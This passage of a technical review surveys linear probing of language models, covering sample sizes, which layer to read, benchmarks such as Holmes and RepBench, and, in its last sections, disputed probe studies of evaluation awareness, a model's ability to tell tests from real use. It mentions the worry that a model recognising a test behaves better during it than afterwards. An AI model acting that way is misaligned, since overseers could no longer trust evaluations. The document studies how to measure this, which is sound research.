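| GloVe vectors with and without weaker noise (variance 0.03) | tense | 16,384 |
| Logistic regression and a small MLP, both on BERT | detect swapped words | more than 16,384 |

Comparing BERT with GloVe needed many more examples because their accuracy differed by only about 3 points, whereas damaging BERT lowered its accuracy by around 13. Many comparisons between neighbouring model sizes also involve differences of only a few points, so they would need test sets with thousands of examples.

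Zhu and colleagues also propose a formula for turning the difference seen in a pilot study into a recommended number of training examples, but it miscounts the possible settings of a probe. A probe with 769 weights of 32 bits each has 2^(32 × 769) possible settings, while the formula uses 2^32 × 769, so moving from width 768 to 8,192 raises the recommendation by only about 5%. With the correct count, it would rise more than tenfold, and the comparison between BERT and GloVe would need over 100 million examples. The bound behind the formula is too loose to be a practical guide, but the power measurements in the table do not depend on it.

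Statistical power matters most when a probe detects no signal. Hai and Li treat a probe score as a statistical test of whether AUROC differs from 0.5. For a balanced test set of 100 examples, the standard deviation of AUROC under guessing is 0.058. The probe's true AUROC must be about 0.64 to have an 80% chance of detection at the 5% level. With 1,000 examples, 0.55 is enough. These figures assume a single held-out test set. Cross-validation increased the spread by 20% to 31% in their checks. With the safety margin they adopted, the required AUROC rises to about 0.70 for 100 examples and 0.56 for 1,000.

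Width affects this calculation only indirectly. If a wide probe has too few training examples, its true AUROC falls, so the same test set is less likely to detect the property. A null result for a larger model may therefore reflect only a lack of training data.

Probe scores also depend on the share of texts that contain evidence of the property. Hai and Li probed six models for gender, race, religion and age, using sentences with and without words that indicate a group. When every sentence contained such a word, all the models scored close to 1.0, so the scores could not be used to rank them. If only 30% of sentences contain one, even an ideal probe scores about 0.755, because in 49% of pairs neither sentence contains evidence and the probe gets half of those wrong. Raw scores therefore can't be used to compare models tested on texts with different shares of evidence.

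### Which layer and module to read

The best evidence on depth comes from Odonnat and colleagues. They probed nine language models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families on 24 text classification tasks in 31 languages, such as identifying the topic of a news article or the sentiment of a review. They recorded activations at eight places in every layer, including the residual stream, the attention output and several steps inside the MLP. They then averaged the activations over each text's tokens and trained logistic regression on the result, running more than 54,000 evaluations in total.

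The most useful place was usually the second normalisation layer. Before a token's vector enters the MLP, the model makes a rescaled copy of it, and the probe reads that copy. It was part of the best combination of layer and module in eight of the nine models. Its accuracy peaked at around 70% depth in Qwen3 and near 50% in Llama 3 and Gemma 3. Odonnat and colleagues therefore propose a fixed rule of reading this module at 60% depth. The table gives average accuracy in per cent:

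| Model | Residual stream, last layer | Residual stream, 60% depth | Second normalisation, 60% depth | Best layer and module |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 55.5 | 56.1 | 57.6 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 56.6 | 56.7 | 59.4 | 60.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 57.6 | 58.3 | 61.1 | 61.6 |
| Llama 3 1B | 56.6 | 55.5 | 58.6 | 58.6 |
| Llama 3 3B | 58.9 | 59.7 | 61.1 | 61.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.9 | 61.3 | 62.3 | 62.8 |
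| Gemma 3 1B | 59.1 | 59.3 | 61.1 | 61.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 60.9 | 61.7 | 63.1 | 63.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 61.5 | 62.6 | 64.2 | 64.3 |

The gain from probing the best location instead of the last layer rises with model size in two families, from 2.5 to 4.1 points in Qwen3 and from 2.0 to 2.9 in Llama 3. On average, the fixed rule achieves 86% of this gain. Picking the best layer of the residual stream achieves only 39%, so the choice of module matters at least as much as the choice of layer.

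A protocol that probes only the last layer, as the Holmes benchmark does, would therefore tend to understate the advantage of larger models. Qwen3 8B leads Qwen3 1.7B by 2.1 points at the last layer and by 3.5 at the best location. For Llama 3, the 8B model leads the 1B model by 3.3 points at the last layer, 3.7 under the fixed rule and 5.8 in the residual stream at 60% depth. Comparisons between families also change. Qwen3 8B trails Gemma 3 1B by 1.5 points at the last layer but is level with it under the fixed rule.

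Cho and colleagues found a similar pattern for the correctness of answers. In the three GPT-2 models the last layer was best, while in the eight larger models the best layer lay at 46% to 75% depth. Again it came later in the Qwen models (61% to 75%) than in the Llama models (46% to 56%). Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.92 at its best layer and 0.87 at its last. Its lead over GPT-2-Large, which scored 0.84, would thus shrink from 0.08 to 0.03 if the protocol read only last layers. (Size may not be the cause of that lead, because all their models above 1 billion parameters were instruction-tuned and the GPT-2 models were not.)

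It may be too early to adopt the 60% rule as a standard. Odonnat and colleagues chose it using the same models and tasks they evaluated it on. They also trained each probe on only 8 to 16 examples per label, so every probe had more than enough weights to fit its training set perfectly. More data could change which layer is best, as it did when Whitney and colleagues varied the number of tagging examples for ELMo.

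Part of the advantage may come from the rescaling. It gives tokens similar weight in the average, whereas in the residual stream a token with a very long vector can dominate. It also affects how strongly the probe's penalty acts, and the penalty was the same for all models and modules. In a parallel study of 15 image models, Odonnat and colleagues standardised the activations before probing, and the second normalisation layer was part of the best combination in only 9% of cases. Image models differ from language models in other ways, but repeating the language experiments with standardised activations would show how much of the gain depends on scale.

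In the image models, the best place to probe was usually the output of the MLP's activation function, which is typically several times as wide as the residual stream. Choosing which module to probe can therefore also change the width of the probe's input. But width alone does not explain the result. In a standard image transformer with 307 million parameters, accuracy was 66.0% for the residual stream at the last layer and 68.2% for the activation function's output, but only 64.3% for that function's input, which is as wide as its output.

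Averages over 24 tasks also hide large differences. The fixed rule beat the last layer in 78% of model-task combinations, but did worse on average for sarcasm in Korean and for the topics of tweets. On tweet topics, Qwen3 4B and Llama 3 3B were almost equal at the last layer (65.6% and 66.0%), but scored 60.1% and 67.5% under the fixed rule. For a single property, a rule that works well on average can create or hide a difference between models.

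### Choosing the best layer afterwards

Using test scores to choose each model's best layer inflates the result, and the inflation is larger for models with more layers. Every score contains some random error, and the highest of many scores is likely to be one whose error was favourable. Suppose that a probe's true AUROC is 0.80 at every layer and that each measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.02. The highest score would average about 0.835 for a model with 16 layers and 0.845 for one with 48, although the true AUROC is the same in both. Choosing among eight modules in each layer would raise these averages to about 0.852 and 0.859. In practice the inflation is smaller, because neighbouring layers make similar errors on the same test examples.

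Odonnat and colleagues acknowledge this by presenting their best locations as upper limits. Cho and colleagues tested for inflation with nested cross-validation, which uses one part of the data to select the settings and another to calculate the score. They found a difference of 0.005 for Qwen2-7B and no inflation for GPT-2-Large. However, the settings they list for this check are numbers of components, not layers. Layer had a far larger effect in their data. With five components, one model's AUROC ranged from 0.52 at the first layer to 0.92 at the best.

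A protocol can avoid the problem by fixing the relative depth beforehand or by choosing the layer on development data not used for the final score. In either case, it is useful to plot the score at every layer, particularly since the best layer can shift with the wording of the prompt. The protocol also needs to define relative depth exactly. Cho and colleagues place the same layer of Mistral-7B at 75% depth in one part of their paper and 72% in another, apparently because the layers are numbered from one in one case and from zero in the other. In a model with 16 layers, the same ambiguity would change the relative depth by about six percentage points.

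### Moving a probe to another model

Cho and colleagues measured how much accuracy a probe loses when it is moved to another model. A probe trained on GPT-2 scored 0.59 on the activations of GPT-2-Medium, compared with 0.68 for a probe trained on GPT-2-Medium itself under the same procedure. A probe trained on GPT-2-Medium scored 0.50 on GPT-2, the same as guessing. Scores between GPT-2 and Qwen2-7B ranged from 0.44 to 0.48 after projection to a common number of dimensions.

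Despite these failures, the models may still encode correctness in related ways. Reducing two models' representations to the same number of dimensions does not align their coordinates, but Sadeghi and Becker learned maps between models that aligned them well enough for transferred probes to keep most of their accuracy. Cho and colleagues also found some structure common to the models. In each model, a few dimensions were enough to separate correct from incorrect answers, and distances to the two class averages separated them about as well as a trained probe did.

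## Surveys of many models under one protocol

Most probing studies cover only a few models, so readers can seldom compare their scores. In *Holmes*, Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues (2024) searched about 28,000 papers from 2015 to August 2023 and found 274 that probed language models for linguistic properties. Together these studies covered 289 tasks and 161 models, but very unevenly. Researchers had tried 72% of the tasks on BERT and 42% on RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. They had tried part-of-speech tagging, the most common task, on 23% of the models, and no other task on more than 20%. Studies of probing methods covered only 24 models and 36 tasks in total.

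### The Holmes benchmark

Holmes was the first broad attempt to test many models with one procedure, which has five steps. It combines 208 English datasets: 19 on morphology (the forms of words), 75 on syntax, 67 on semantics, 19 on reasoning (such as detecting negation) and 28 on discourse (how parts of a text connect).

1. Run the texts through the model and record the last layer's activations, averaging them where the item is a phrase or a sentence.
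2. Train a linear probe with the same settings for every model, usually on 70% of the data, with 10% for tuning and 20% for testing.
3. Repeat with five random seeds.
4. Score classification tasks by macro F1, which gives rare labels the same weight as common ones, and quantities by correlation.
5. Compare the model with every other model on every dataset. The share of comparisons it wins is its mean winning rate.

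The 59 models included encoders, decoders and combinations of the two. In an encoder such as BERT, a token's representation can depend on the words before and after it, whereas in a decoder such as GPT-2 or Llama, it can depend only on earlier words.

Larger models did better. Winning rates ranged from about 20% to 60% in the Pythia family (decoders with 70 million to 12 billion parameters) and from about 40% to 70% in the T5 family (encoder-decoders with 60 million to 11 billion parameters). Scores for morphology and syntax improved abruptly at around 0.5 billion parameters in Pythia and 1 billion in T5, while scores for the other three types rose more steadily.

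Architecture also mattered. Among models with up to 220 million parameters, five encoders had a winning rate of 52%, compared with 21% for six decoders. On the 20 most common words in the tagging data, even Llama-2 with 70 billion parameters did worse than BERT with 110 million. Waldis and colleagues suggest that a decoder represents a common word such as "the" less consistently because the available context depends on the word's position in the sentence.

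Instruction tuning also changed the scores. Four instruction-tuned versions of the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 model had winning rates between 4 points below and 7 points above the original's, so models of the same size and origin can differ by 11 points.

Running Holmes on a 70-billion-parameter model takes about six GPU-days to process the texts and two more for the probes. FlashHolmes, a reduced version, drops 18 datasets with restricted licences and keeps 1/32 of the training examples, which cuts the computation to about 3% of the original. A model's rank, averaged over the remaining 190 or so datasets, then shifts by at most about 1.5 places, with 95% confidence. The order of models may still change a lot on any one dataset, since changing the number of examples reversed the order of ELMo's representations on a single tagging task.

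### Weak points in the Holmes rankings

A model's winning rate depends on which other models are in the pool. Suppose model A beats model B on 60 of 100 datasets, giving A a rate of 60% and B a rate of 40%. Now add a model C that beats A on every dataset and loses to B only on the 40 datasets where B beat A. A's rate falls to 30% while B's stays at 40%, so B now ranks above A, although neither model has changed. This matters for Holmes because 16 of its 59 models are Pythias, in eight sizes and two versions of each, so any model that does well against Pythia collects many wins. The rate also ignores margins, since a lead of 0.001 counts as much as a lead of 0.2. The F1 scores on each dataset have neither problem, so they are a better basis for comparing models added later.

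The controls are weaker than they appear. To save computation, Waldis and colleagues calculated selectivity, which averaged 0.31, only for models with 10 to 200 million parameters. They therefore did not check the widest models, where a probe can memorise most easily. On two-way tasks, scores of about 0.6 to 0.9 went with selectivities of about 0.2 to 0.5. This implies control scores near 0.4, no better than guessing, so subtracting them corrects almost nothing. Waldis and colleagues also treat the correlation between task scores and selectivity (0.65) as evidence that the scores are reliable. But if selectivity is the task score minus a control score that hardly varies, much of that correlation is automatic.

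Part of the encoders' lead may come from the rule of probing only the last layer. This is an inference, since Waldis and colleagues probed no other layer. BERT learns by filling in hidden words, so its last layer has to identify the word at its own position. A decoder's last layer has to predict the next word, so it has less need to retain grammatical information about the current one. Odonnat and colleagues found that the best depth to probe also differs between families of decoders.

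### RepBench

Holmes relies on datasets that linguists labelled. In *RepBench*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) instead turned ordinary AI benchmarks into probing data. They collected 13,427 benchmark papers, extracted what each one claimed to measure, and grouped the results into 182 categories. They used the 94 categories that suited plain text as probing targets. For each target they gathered texts from at least two independent benchmarks, 44,387 texts in all. They reviewed by hand 64 doubtful matches between a dataset and a target, and removed 25.

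A positive example for "formal mathematical reasoning" is a word problem about painting houses, and a negative example is a question from a test of social bias. The readout therefore detects what kind of task a text poses, not whether the model can do it.

The main safeguard is leave-one-benchmark-out testing:

1. Set one of the target's benchmarks aside.
2. Train on texts from its other benchmarks and on half of a pool of negatives, which takes at most 30 texts from any one dataset.
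3. Calculate the AUROC on the benchmark set aside, against the other half of the negatives.
4. Repeat for each benchmark and take the median.

With ordinary random splits, AUROC came close to 1.0 for almost every target, because a probe can recognise the style of a dataset it has already seen. In a separate test, the researchers averaged the activations for a target over one set of benchmarks, then tried to identify the same target, among 16, from other benchmarks. Using three benchmarks on each side instead of one raised the success rate from 21% to 34%, and every model improved.

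The table gives the average AUROC over the 94 targets for 12 models. The principal-component readout picks the best of the activations' ten main components. J-Lens scores how strongly an activation favours a word that names the target, using a fitted map from a middle layer to the model's output.

| Model | Difference of means | Principal component | Logistic regression | J-Lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
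| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.805 | 0.759 | 0.805 | 0.690 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.813 | 0.757 | 0.812 | 0.650 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.830 | 0.773 | 0.831 | 0.654 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.821 | 0.768 | 0.807 | 0.684 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.833 | 0.787 | 0.814 | 0.626 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.829 | 0.775 | 0.820 | 0.718 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.823 | 0.778 | 0.813 | 0.699 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen3-8B | 0.777 | 0.724 | 0.781 | 0.634 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.825 | 0.784 | 0.809 | 0.679 |
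| Gemma-4-12B | 0.828 | 0.783 | 0.813 | 0.640 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.834 | 0.777 | 0.805 | 0.630 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.751 | 0.699 | 0.787 | 0.645 |

Size makes little difference. From Qwen3-0.6B to Qwen3-32B, the score rises by 0.028 with the first two readouts and 0.009 with logistic regression, and it falls by 0.064 with J-Lens. Training matters more here. R1-Distill-Qwen3-8B has the same architecture as Qwen3-8B but learned from another model's written reasoning, and its difference-of-means score is 0.044 lower. (DeepSeek-V4-Flash is by far the largest model in the table and has the lowest score in two columns, but its architecture required a different way of recording activations and it ran without a chat template.)

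These small differences may not be reliable, because the paper reports conflicting scores for the same models. Its main results give Qwen3-8B a difference-of-means score of 0.821 at its best depth, but its breakdown by depth never goes above 0.785 for that model. For Gemma-2-9B, the two figures are 0.825 and 0.792. Both discrepancies are larger than the gain from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters.

Word choice explains much of the signal. Li and colleagues split each target's benchmarks into two halves and tried to match the halves using either activations or counts of words and word pairs. Matching by activations identified the right target among 94 in 12.0% of cases, compared with 10.1% for word counts and 1.0% for random groupings. On a pairwise measure similar to AUROC, activations scored 0.755 and word counts 0.736. They did not run word counts through the leave-one-benchmark-out test, so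 word counts can't be compared directly with the results in the table. But if vocabulary carries most of the information, a model with 0.6 billion parameters already captures what the task requires.

Some targets are also hard to interpret. Difference-of-means scores vary far more between targets than between models. Averaged over the 12 models, they range from 0.49 for reasoning about graphs to 1.00 for summarisation. The sample text for "preference inference and alignment" is an old Catalan marriage record from a text-recognition benchmark. The sample for "social pragmatic alignment" is a file pointer with no readable text, yet that target scores 0.91. The three summarisation benchmarks at first all ended with the same instruction to summarise. Scores stayed above 0.99 when the researchers reworded the instruction for each benchmark, but every text still ended with a request for a summary,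 and the probe reads the last token.

RepBench data can replace purpose-built data in at least one case. The test used a direction for harmful requests, which Llama-3-8B-Instruct normally refuses. The direction separated new harmful prompts from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.9996 when built from RepBench texts and 1.0000 when built from the purpose-built texts. Both scores are so close to perfect that the test would not reveal a moderate difference in quality.

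### Random seeds, inflection and grammaticality

Surveys usually test one copy of each model, so a difference between two sizes could be due to chance in training. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) measured this variation. They trained nine new copies of Pythia at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, changing only the initial weights and the order and grouping of the training texts. Including the original, there were ten runs per size. They then probed for seven properties, including parts of speech, named entities and sentiment, using a learned weighted average of all layers.

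Macro F1 rose with model size on both grammatical and semantic tasks and varied little between seeds. Final description lengths on grammatical tasks were similar at all sizes, so whether grammar improves with size in these models depends on the metric. On semantic tasks such as named entities and sentiment, the models above 100 million parameters needed fewer bits, by 5 to 10 percentage points relative to an untrained model.

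Two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters had sudden spikes in training loss and unusually low accuracy on ordinary question-answering tests. A survey with only one model of that size could have happened to use one of these runs. Van der Wal and colleagues stopped at 410 million parameters because of the cost, so it is still unknown how much seeds matter for models with billions of parameters.

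*Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2026) probed 25 models in six languages for a word's lemma, which is its dictionary form, and its inflection, which is its grammatical form, such as past tense or plural. Inflection was decodable throughout each model, while the lemma became harder to decode with depth. In the preprint (Li and Subramani, 2025), linear probes for inflection scored roughly 0.9 to 1.0 at every layer in models with 110 million to 8 billion parameters, with somewhat lower scores in Turkish. Accuracy for English lemmas started at 0.8 to 1.0 and then declined by very different amounts in different models.

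These results complicate the suspicion that Holmes favours one architecture by reading the last layer. Decoders keep inflection readable through the last layer, so reading it there should lower their scores on that property only slightly. The steepest loss of the lemma, from 0.9 to 0.3, occurred in an encoder, DeBERTa-v3-Large, while the decoder Pythia-6.9B lost relatively little. Any such advantage probably holds for only some properties.

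Probe performance improves most with model size for grammaticality. *Linear representations of grammaticality* tests a difference-of-means probe on 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. The probe was trained on example sentences from the linguistics literature and tested on 67 datasets from BLiMP, a benchmark of grammatical and ungrammatical sentence pairs. It counted as successful on a dataset if its accuracy was significantly higher than with shuffled labels, by at least five percentage points. It succeeded on 9 of the 67 datasets (13.4%) for Pythia-14M and on 63 (94.0%) for Qwen3-14B.

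Some of this growth may not reflect an increase in what the models know. All 25 models, including the smallest, give the grammatical sentence the higher probability more often than chance. When comparing the sentences in each pair, the probe scored up to 13.4 points lower than the model's own probabilities in small models and up to 6.9 points higher in large ones. Small models evidently have grammatical information that this probe misses. One reason may be that they represent different kinds of error separately. Probes did better on the kind of error they were trained on than on other kinds, and this gap was widest in small and mid-sized models. A single direction that works for many kinds of error seems to be present in larger models and largely absent in smaller ones.

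### Why the surveys disagree about size

The simplest explanation for why model size matters more on some tests than others is that some leave more room for improvement. Probes for inflection score above 0.9 on nearly every model, so larger models can barely do better. Inflection is also usually visible in the word itself ("walked", "dogs"). RepBench leaves room above 0.8, but its targets may differ mostly in vocabulary, which small models handle well. The grammaticality test pairs nearly identical sentences and uses kinds of error that the probe was not trained on, so word form and vocabulary don't help much.

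The range of model sizes also affects what a survey can detect. PolyPythias and the grammaticality study start at 14 million parameters, and the Pythia models in Holmes start at 70 million. RepBench starts at 0.6 billion, just above the size at which Waldis and colleagues saw scores for morphology and syntax rise sharply in Pythia, so a survey starting there would miss most of that growth.

Some of the disagreement comes from the units in which results are reported. Suppose two models score 54% and 56% on every grammaticality dataset, shuffled labels give 50%, and the threshold for success is 55%. With enough repeats, the first model has a success rate of 0% and the second 100%. A winning rate also exaggerates small differences, since a model that is slightly better on every dataset wins every comparison. RepBench averages AUROC, so small differences stay small. The rise from 20% to 60% in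 Holmes and the rise of 0.028 in RepBench therefore measure different things, and could reflect similar changes in the underlying scores.

### Model rankings under a different readout

Each readout in RepBench ranks a different model first: Gemma-4-31B for the difference of means, Qwen3-32B for the principal component, Qwen3-4B for logistic regression and Qwen3.5-9B for J-Lens. Across all 12 models, the rankings from the first three readouts correlate with one another at 0.57 to 0.76 (Spearman's rank correlation, where 1 means the same order). Much of this agreement comes from R1-Distill-Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which all three rank in the last two places. Without those two models, the correlations fall to between 0.27 and 0.59. The J-Lens ranking correlates only weakly with the other three, at −0.21 to 0.26 across the 12 models.

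The models' scores are too close for their ranking to be stable. Gemma-4-31B has about fifty times as many parameters as Qwen3-0.6B, but it leads by only 0.029 with the difference of means, and the two are level with logistic regression. Overfitting may partly explain this. A typical RepBench target leaves at most about 1,650 texts for training, while Qwen3-8B's representations have 4,096 dimensions. The logistic regression also used the same penalty for every model, as did the linear regression in Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan's essay study.

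The clearest evidence that rankings can stay stable when the probe changes comes from DNA models, which are built like language models but trained on genetic sequences. *GENEB* (Ledneva, Nuridinov and Kuznetsov, 2026) tested 40 of them on 100 classification tasks in 13 categories, using logistic regression on frozen activations and five random seeds. It reports that the ranking stayed stable with non-linear probes and was nearly the same whether it averaged scores over tasks or over categories (a correlation of 0.988).

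GENEB is probably more stable than RepBench for several reasons. It has more models, and their scores are further apart. On its scale, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, GenomeOcean-500M scores 0.550 and the similar-sized eccDNAMamba 0.419, even though both were trained on many species and split their sequences in the same way. GENEB's two kinds of probe are also more alike than J-Lens and logistic regression, since both learn from the same labels. A ranking stays the same when the gaps between models are larger than the changes a new readout makes to individual scores.

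The results were stable across probes but varied across tasks. Ledneva and colleagues found a correlation of 0.573 between model size and average score, but within categories it ranged from 0.240 for identifying which stretches of DNA are accessible to the cell's machinery to 0.587 for identifying chemical marks on the proteins that package DNA. In 25 pairs, the smaller model beat one at least five times its size. Encoders scored higher overall than decoders in all six pairs with matched training data and tokenization, in line with Holmes, though the order varied between categories.

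The pattern across layers can also depend on the probe. In the inflection study, linear probes and small MLPs gave nearly identical results, which stayed flat across layers. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, scored only 0.65 to 0.90 and declined with depth. Researchers using only random forests might have concluded that models gradually lose information about inflection.

Models rank very differently when they are asked direct questions instead of being probed. Waldis and colleagues compared 40 decoders on 22 BLiMP datasets, once with probes and once with the multiple-choice prompts of HELM, a widely used benchmark. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.05. Most of the prompted results were below chance, so the prompts were probably measuring how well models handle the question format rather than how well they know grammar.

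## How much of a probe score depends on the prompt

Researchers build many probes by contrasting two kinds of prompt, and the wording they choose for each can affect the results. One example is a dispute about evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell whether it is being tested or used for real work. Safety researchers care about this ability because a model that recognises a test might behave better during it than afterwards. Two studies used nearly the same probe to check whether the internal signal of being tested grows with model size, and they reported opposite trends.

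### The disagreement over model size

Both studies follow a method that Nguyen and colleagues published in 2025:

1. Take 203 questions such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM evaluation?", each with two possible answers, A and B. Add each answer in turn and record the activation at the answer letter.
2. Average the activations for answers that indicate a test, and subtract the average for answers that indicate real use (deployment). The result is a difference-of-means direction.
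3. Take 400 other prompts from a benchmark called the Situational Awareness Dataset, half labelled as testing and half as deployment. Score every token of each prompt along the direction and average the scores.
4. Calculate the AUROC at every layer and keep the best one.

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, applied this to 15 models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters. Because the direction could rank the two classes in reverse, they used the distance of the AUROC from 0.5 as the score. A score of 0 means guessing and 0.5 means perfect separation. They reported that this score grows with model size as a power law. They left out the Qwen models, whose scores did not grow with size, and cited reports that benchmark data had leaked into Qwen's training.

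In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) tested 11 models, including six from the Qwen2.5 family. In Qwen2.5, the AUROC rose from 0.711 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.792 at 3 billion, fell to 0.690 at 7 billion and was 0.730 at 32 billion. In Gemma 2, it fell steadily from 0.756 at 2 billion to 0.586 at 27 billion. Across all 11 models, the correlation between AUROC and the logarithm of model size works out at about −0.55, compared with +0.60 for Chaudhary and colleagues' 15 models. Within Qwen2.5 alone, the correlation is only about −0.1.

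The two studies used the same 203 questions, so the questions can't explain the disagreement. Their main results come from different models, which might explain it. Another possible cause is an instruction to guess whether a text comes from testing or deployment. According to the blog post *Hidden Evaluation Awareness*, Nguyen and colleagues used this instruction only when building the direction, while Chaudhary and colleagues also used it when scoring the 400 prompts. The post reports results on Gemma 3 for all four combinations of including or omitting the instruction at these two steps. Including it when building the direction lowered the AUROC for the 1-billion-parameter model but substantially raised it for the 4-billion-parameter model, whose best layer moved from the first to one near the end.

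### Thirty-six framings of the same tasks

Noël (2026) tested the effect of wording in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*. Noël wrote six test framings, which introduce a task as a test, such as a benchmark or a certification, and six deployment framings, which introduce it as real use, such as a private chat or a step in an agent's work. Pairing each test framing with each deployment framing gives 36 directions. The task text was byte-for-byte identical, so any difference between the directions comes from the framings. Noël scored each direction on the 400 benchmark prompts with four Qwen2.5 models. The table shows three of the 36 pairs, which use the same test framing (an oversight trial with human supervisors watching) and differ only in the deployment framing.

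| Deployment framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent partway through a task | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| Model behind a commercial app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher who used only the first framing would conclude that evaluation awareness grows with model size. The third framing would suggest that it shrinks, although that decline comes entirely from the smallest model. Across all 36 pairs, the correlation ranged from −0.988 to +0.939, with 21 positive values and 15 negative ones. Every test framing produced both positive and negative correlations, depending on the deployment framing, and so did every deployment framing, depending on the test framing.

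Correlations across only four models easily arise by chance. If every trend were pure noise, there would still be an 83% chance that all six test framings would each show both positive and negative trends. Noël therefore split the 400 prompts into random halves and calculated the trend for each framing pair on both halves. The two sets of trends correlated at 0.776, which corresponds to 0.874 for the full set of prompts, so the trends are not an accident of which test prompts the benchmark contains. But both halves used the same four models, so the check can't show that a framing's trend would hold for a fifth model.

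The framing of the prompts also changes the direction itself. Two directions built with the same framings from different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, while directions built with different framings averaged 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) similarly found that adding an instruction to the prompt made some truth directions almost orthogonal to the originals in early and middle layers.

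However, directions that differ can still perform similarly. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compared directions built from seven types of prompt. Their pairwise cosine similarities ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, yet adding them to a model's activations changed its behaviour by similar amounts on average.

Noël's experiment shows that framing can reverse a size trend, but it doesn't establish that framing caused the published disagreement. Both published correlations lie within the range Noël found, but that range covers nearly everything from −1 to +1, so almost any correlation would lie within it.

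### How much of the variance belongs to the model

To measure how much probe scores depend on the prompt, Noël used generalizability theory, which Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972 for educational and psychological tests. A student's mark on an essay depends on the student but also on the topic and the examiner. In the theory's terms, the student is the object of measurement, and the topic and examiner are facets. Researchers use the theory to estimate how much each contributes to the variation in marks, and then to predict how reliable an average over several topics or examiners would be. For probe scores, the object is the model, and the facets are the prompt framing and the test items.

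The generalizability coefficient is the share of variance in scores that reflects stable differences between models:

Eρ² = σ²(model) / [σ²(model) + σ²(model × framing)/k + σ²(model × item)/n + σ²(residual)/(kn)]

Here k is the number of framings and n is the number of item blocks. Noël divided the 400 prompts into four blocks of 100. The term σ²(model) is the variance between models after averaging over framings and items. The model × framing term measures how much more a change of framing affects some models than others. A framing that raised every model's score by 0.05 would add nothing to this term, because the ranking would stay the same.

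If σ²(model) is set to 1, the coefficients that Noël reports imply that the model × framing variance is about 46, the model × item variance 3.4 and the residual 32. The formula then gives:

| Framings | Test items | Calculation | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 1 / (1 + 46 + 3.4/4 + 32/4) | 0.018 |
| 1 | unlimited | 1 / (1 + 46) | 0.021 |
| unlimited | 400 | 1 / (1 + 3.4/4) | 0.54 |

A common standard for a reliable measurement is a coefficient of 0.80. With one framing, adding test items hardly helps, because the largest error term does not depend on the number of items. Adding runs has a similarly small effect in a tutorial by Kishore (2026), *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, where language models rate how appropriate English learners' written requests are. In its simulated data, repeated runs of one model with one prompt agreed closely (0.93), but the coefficient fell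 to 0.74 when prompts and models were counted as sources of error. Five runs raised it to only 0.78, while two prompts with each of two models raised it to 0.88 at lower cost.

Differences between the models accounted for just 0.8% of the total variance in Noël's scores. The rankings also show little effect of the model. The smallest of the four models came first under 11 of the 36 framing pairs and the largest under 14, while chance alone would put each first under 9. The four models' scores span 0.102 in Manek's results, but only 0.023 when averaged over all 36 pairs.

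Noël recommends about nine framings for comparing models, but this assumes that real differences between models are as large as Manek's scores suggest. With the smaller differences that Noël measured, no number of framings reaches 0.80 on 400 test items. Even with unlimited items, the components above would require more than 180 framings. For OLMo-2, another model family, the measured differences were larger and ten framings were enough. A stricter analysis, which treats test and deployment framings as separate facets because they vary independently, requires 56 test framings. Nine or ten framings is therefore best treated as a minimum.

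### Unstated implementation choices

Even when the prompts are fixed, a published description can leave details of the scoring open. Noël wrote 12 versions of the scoring program, all consistent with the published descriptions. They differed, for example, in which layers counted towards the maximum, whether the average included blank tokens and the start-of-text marker, and whether the program shortened long prompts. These choices accounted for 27.5% of the total variance, more than any other source in that analysis.

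Even details as small as line endings can change a result. Text files can mark the end of a line in two ways, and during Noël's project a file with the wrong kind changed how the model split the text into tokens, which reversed the sign of one of the main results. Noël also couldn't find a simple rule that removes the variation. An early version of the work recommended ignoring the first and last layers, but Noël withdrew the advice after a test on new framings showed no reliable benefit.

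Releasing code doesn't always settle these questions either. Manek's notebook can put the prompts in either the system message or the user's message, but it doesn't record which option produced the published scores. Two of the score files released by the two groups have layers and test items in the opposite order from the others, and the sign of a published size trend depends on which order is correct. Noël contacted both groups about the files, but neither appears to have published a reply to the reanalysis.

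### The score of a direction with no content

A score of 0.19 on this scale seems well above guessing, but the right comparison is not 0. The method takes the best of 24 or more layers and counts a reversed ranking as a success, so even a meaningless direction gets a positive score. Noël measured this floor by adapting the idea of a control task. The direction is an average of differences, one for each question, between the activations for its two answers. Flipping the sign of each difference at random removes the information about which answer indicates a test:

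direction = average of sᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ), where each sᵢ is +1 or −1 at random

Everything else stays the same, including the prompts and the choice of the best layer. Noël averaged the scores from 200 random draws to get a floor for each of the four Qwen2.5 models under each way of presenting the prompts. The floors ranged from 70% to 116% of Manek's published scores. One model scored more than two standard deviations above its floor with the prompts in the system message, and two other models did with the prompts in the user's message. The 7-billion-parameter model's published score of 0.190 was below both of its floors, 0.220 and 0.203.

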